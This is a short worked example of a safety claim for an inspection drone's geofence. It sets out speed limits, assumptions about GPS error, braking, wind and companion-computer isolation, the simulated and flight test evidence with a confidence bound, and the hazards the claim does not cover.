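A safety claim should let a reader find the assumption most likely to fail. The example below is for an inspection drone that navigates by GPS and has passed the tests that apply to it.

**Claim.** The inspection drone, with the tested firmware and settings, stays inside the surveyed site boundary whatever the companion sends through the gateway.

**Limits.** The flight controller caps horizontal speed at 2.5 m/s and lean at 30°. The fence lies 5.6 m inside the site boundary.

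**Assumptions.**

- The drone takes off inside the fence, and its GPS position is never more than 3 m off, including beside the façade.
- Braking takes hold within 0.3 s and reaches 2.5 m/s², with the tested jerk limit.
- The wind does not exceed 8 m/s.
- The flight controller, motors and battery keep working.
- The companion cannot change settings, load firmware or bypass the gateway.

The drone passed the worst-case tests in simulation, on the real board and in free flight. It also completed 300 independent simulated runs without a breach, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a breach is about 1% per run under the sampled conditions.

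**Hazards not covered.**

- Hitting the façade, a window, scaffolding or a cable inside the site.
- Hitting a person who enters the closed area.
- Falling after a collision, a motor failure or a fault in the flight controller's software.
- Inspecting the wrong part of the site, or making a flight that the tenants refused.
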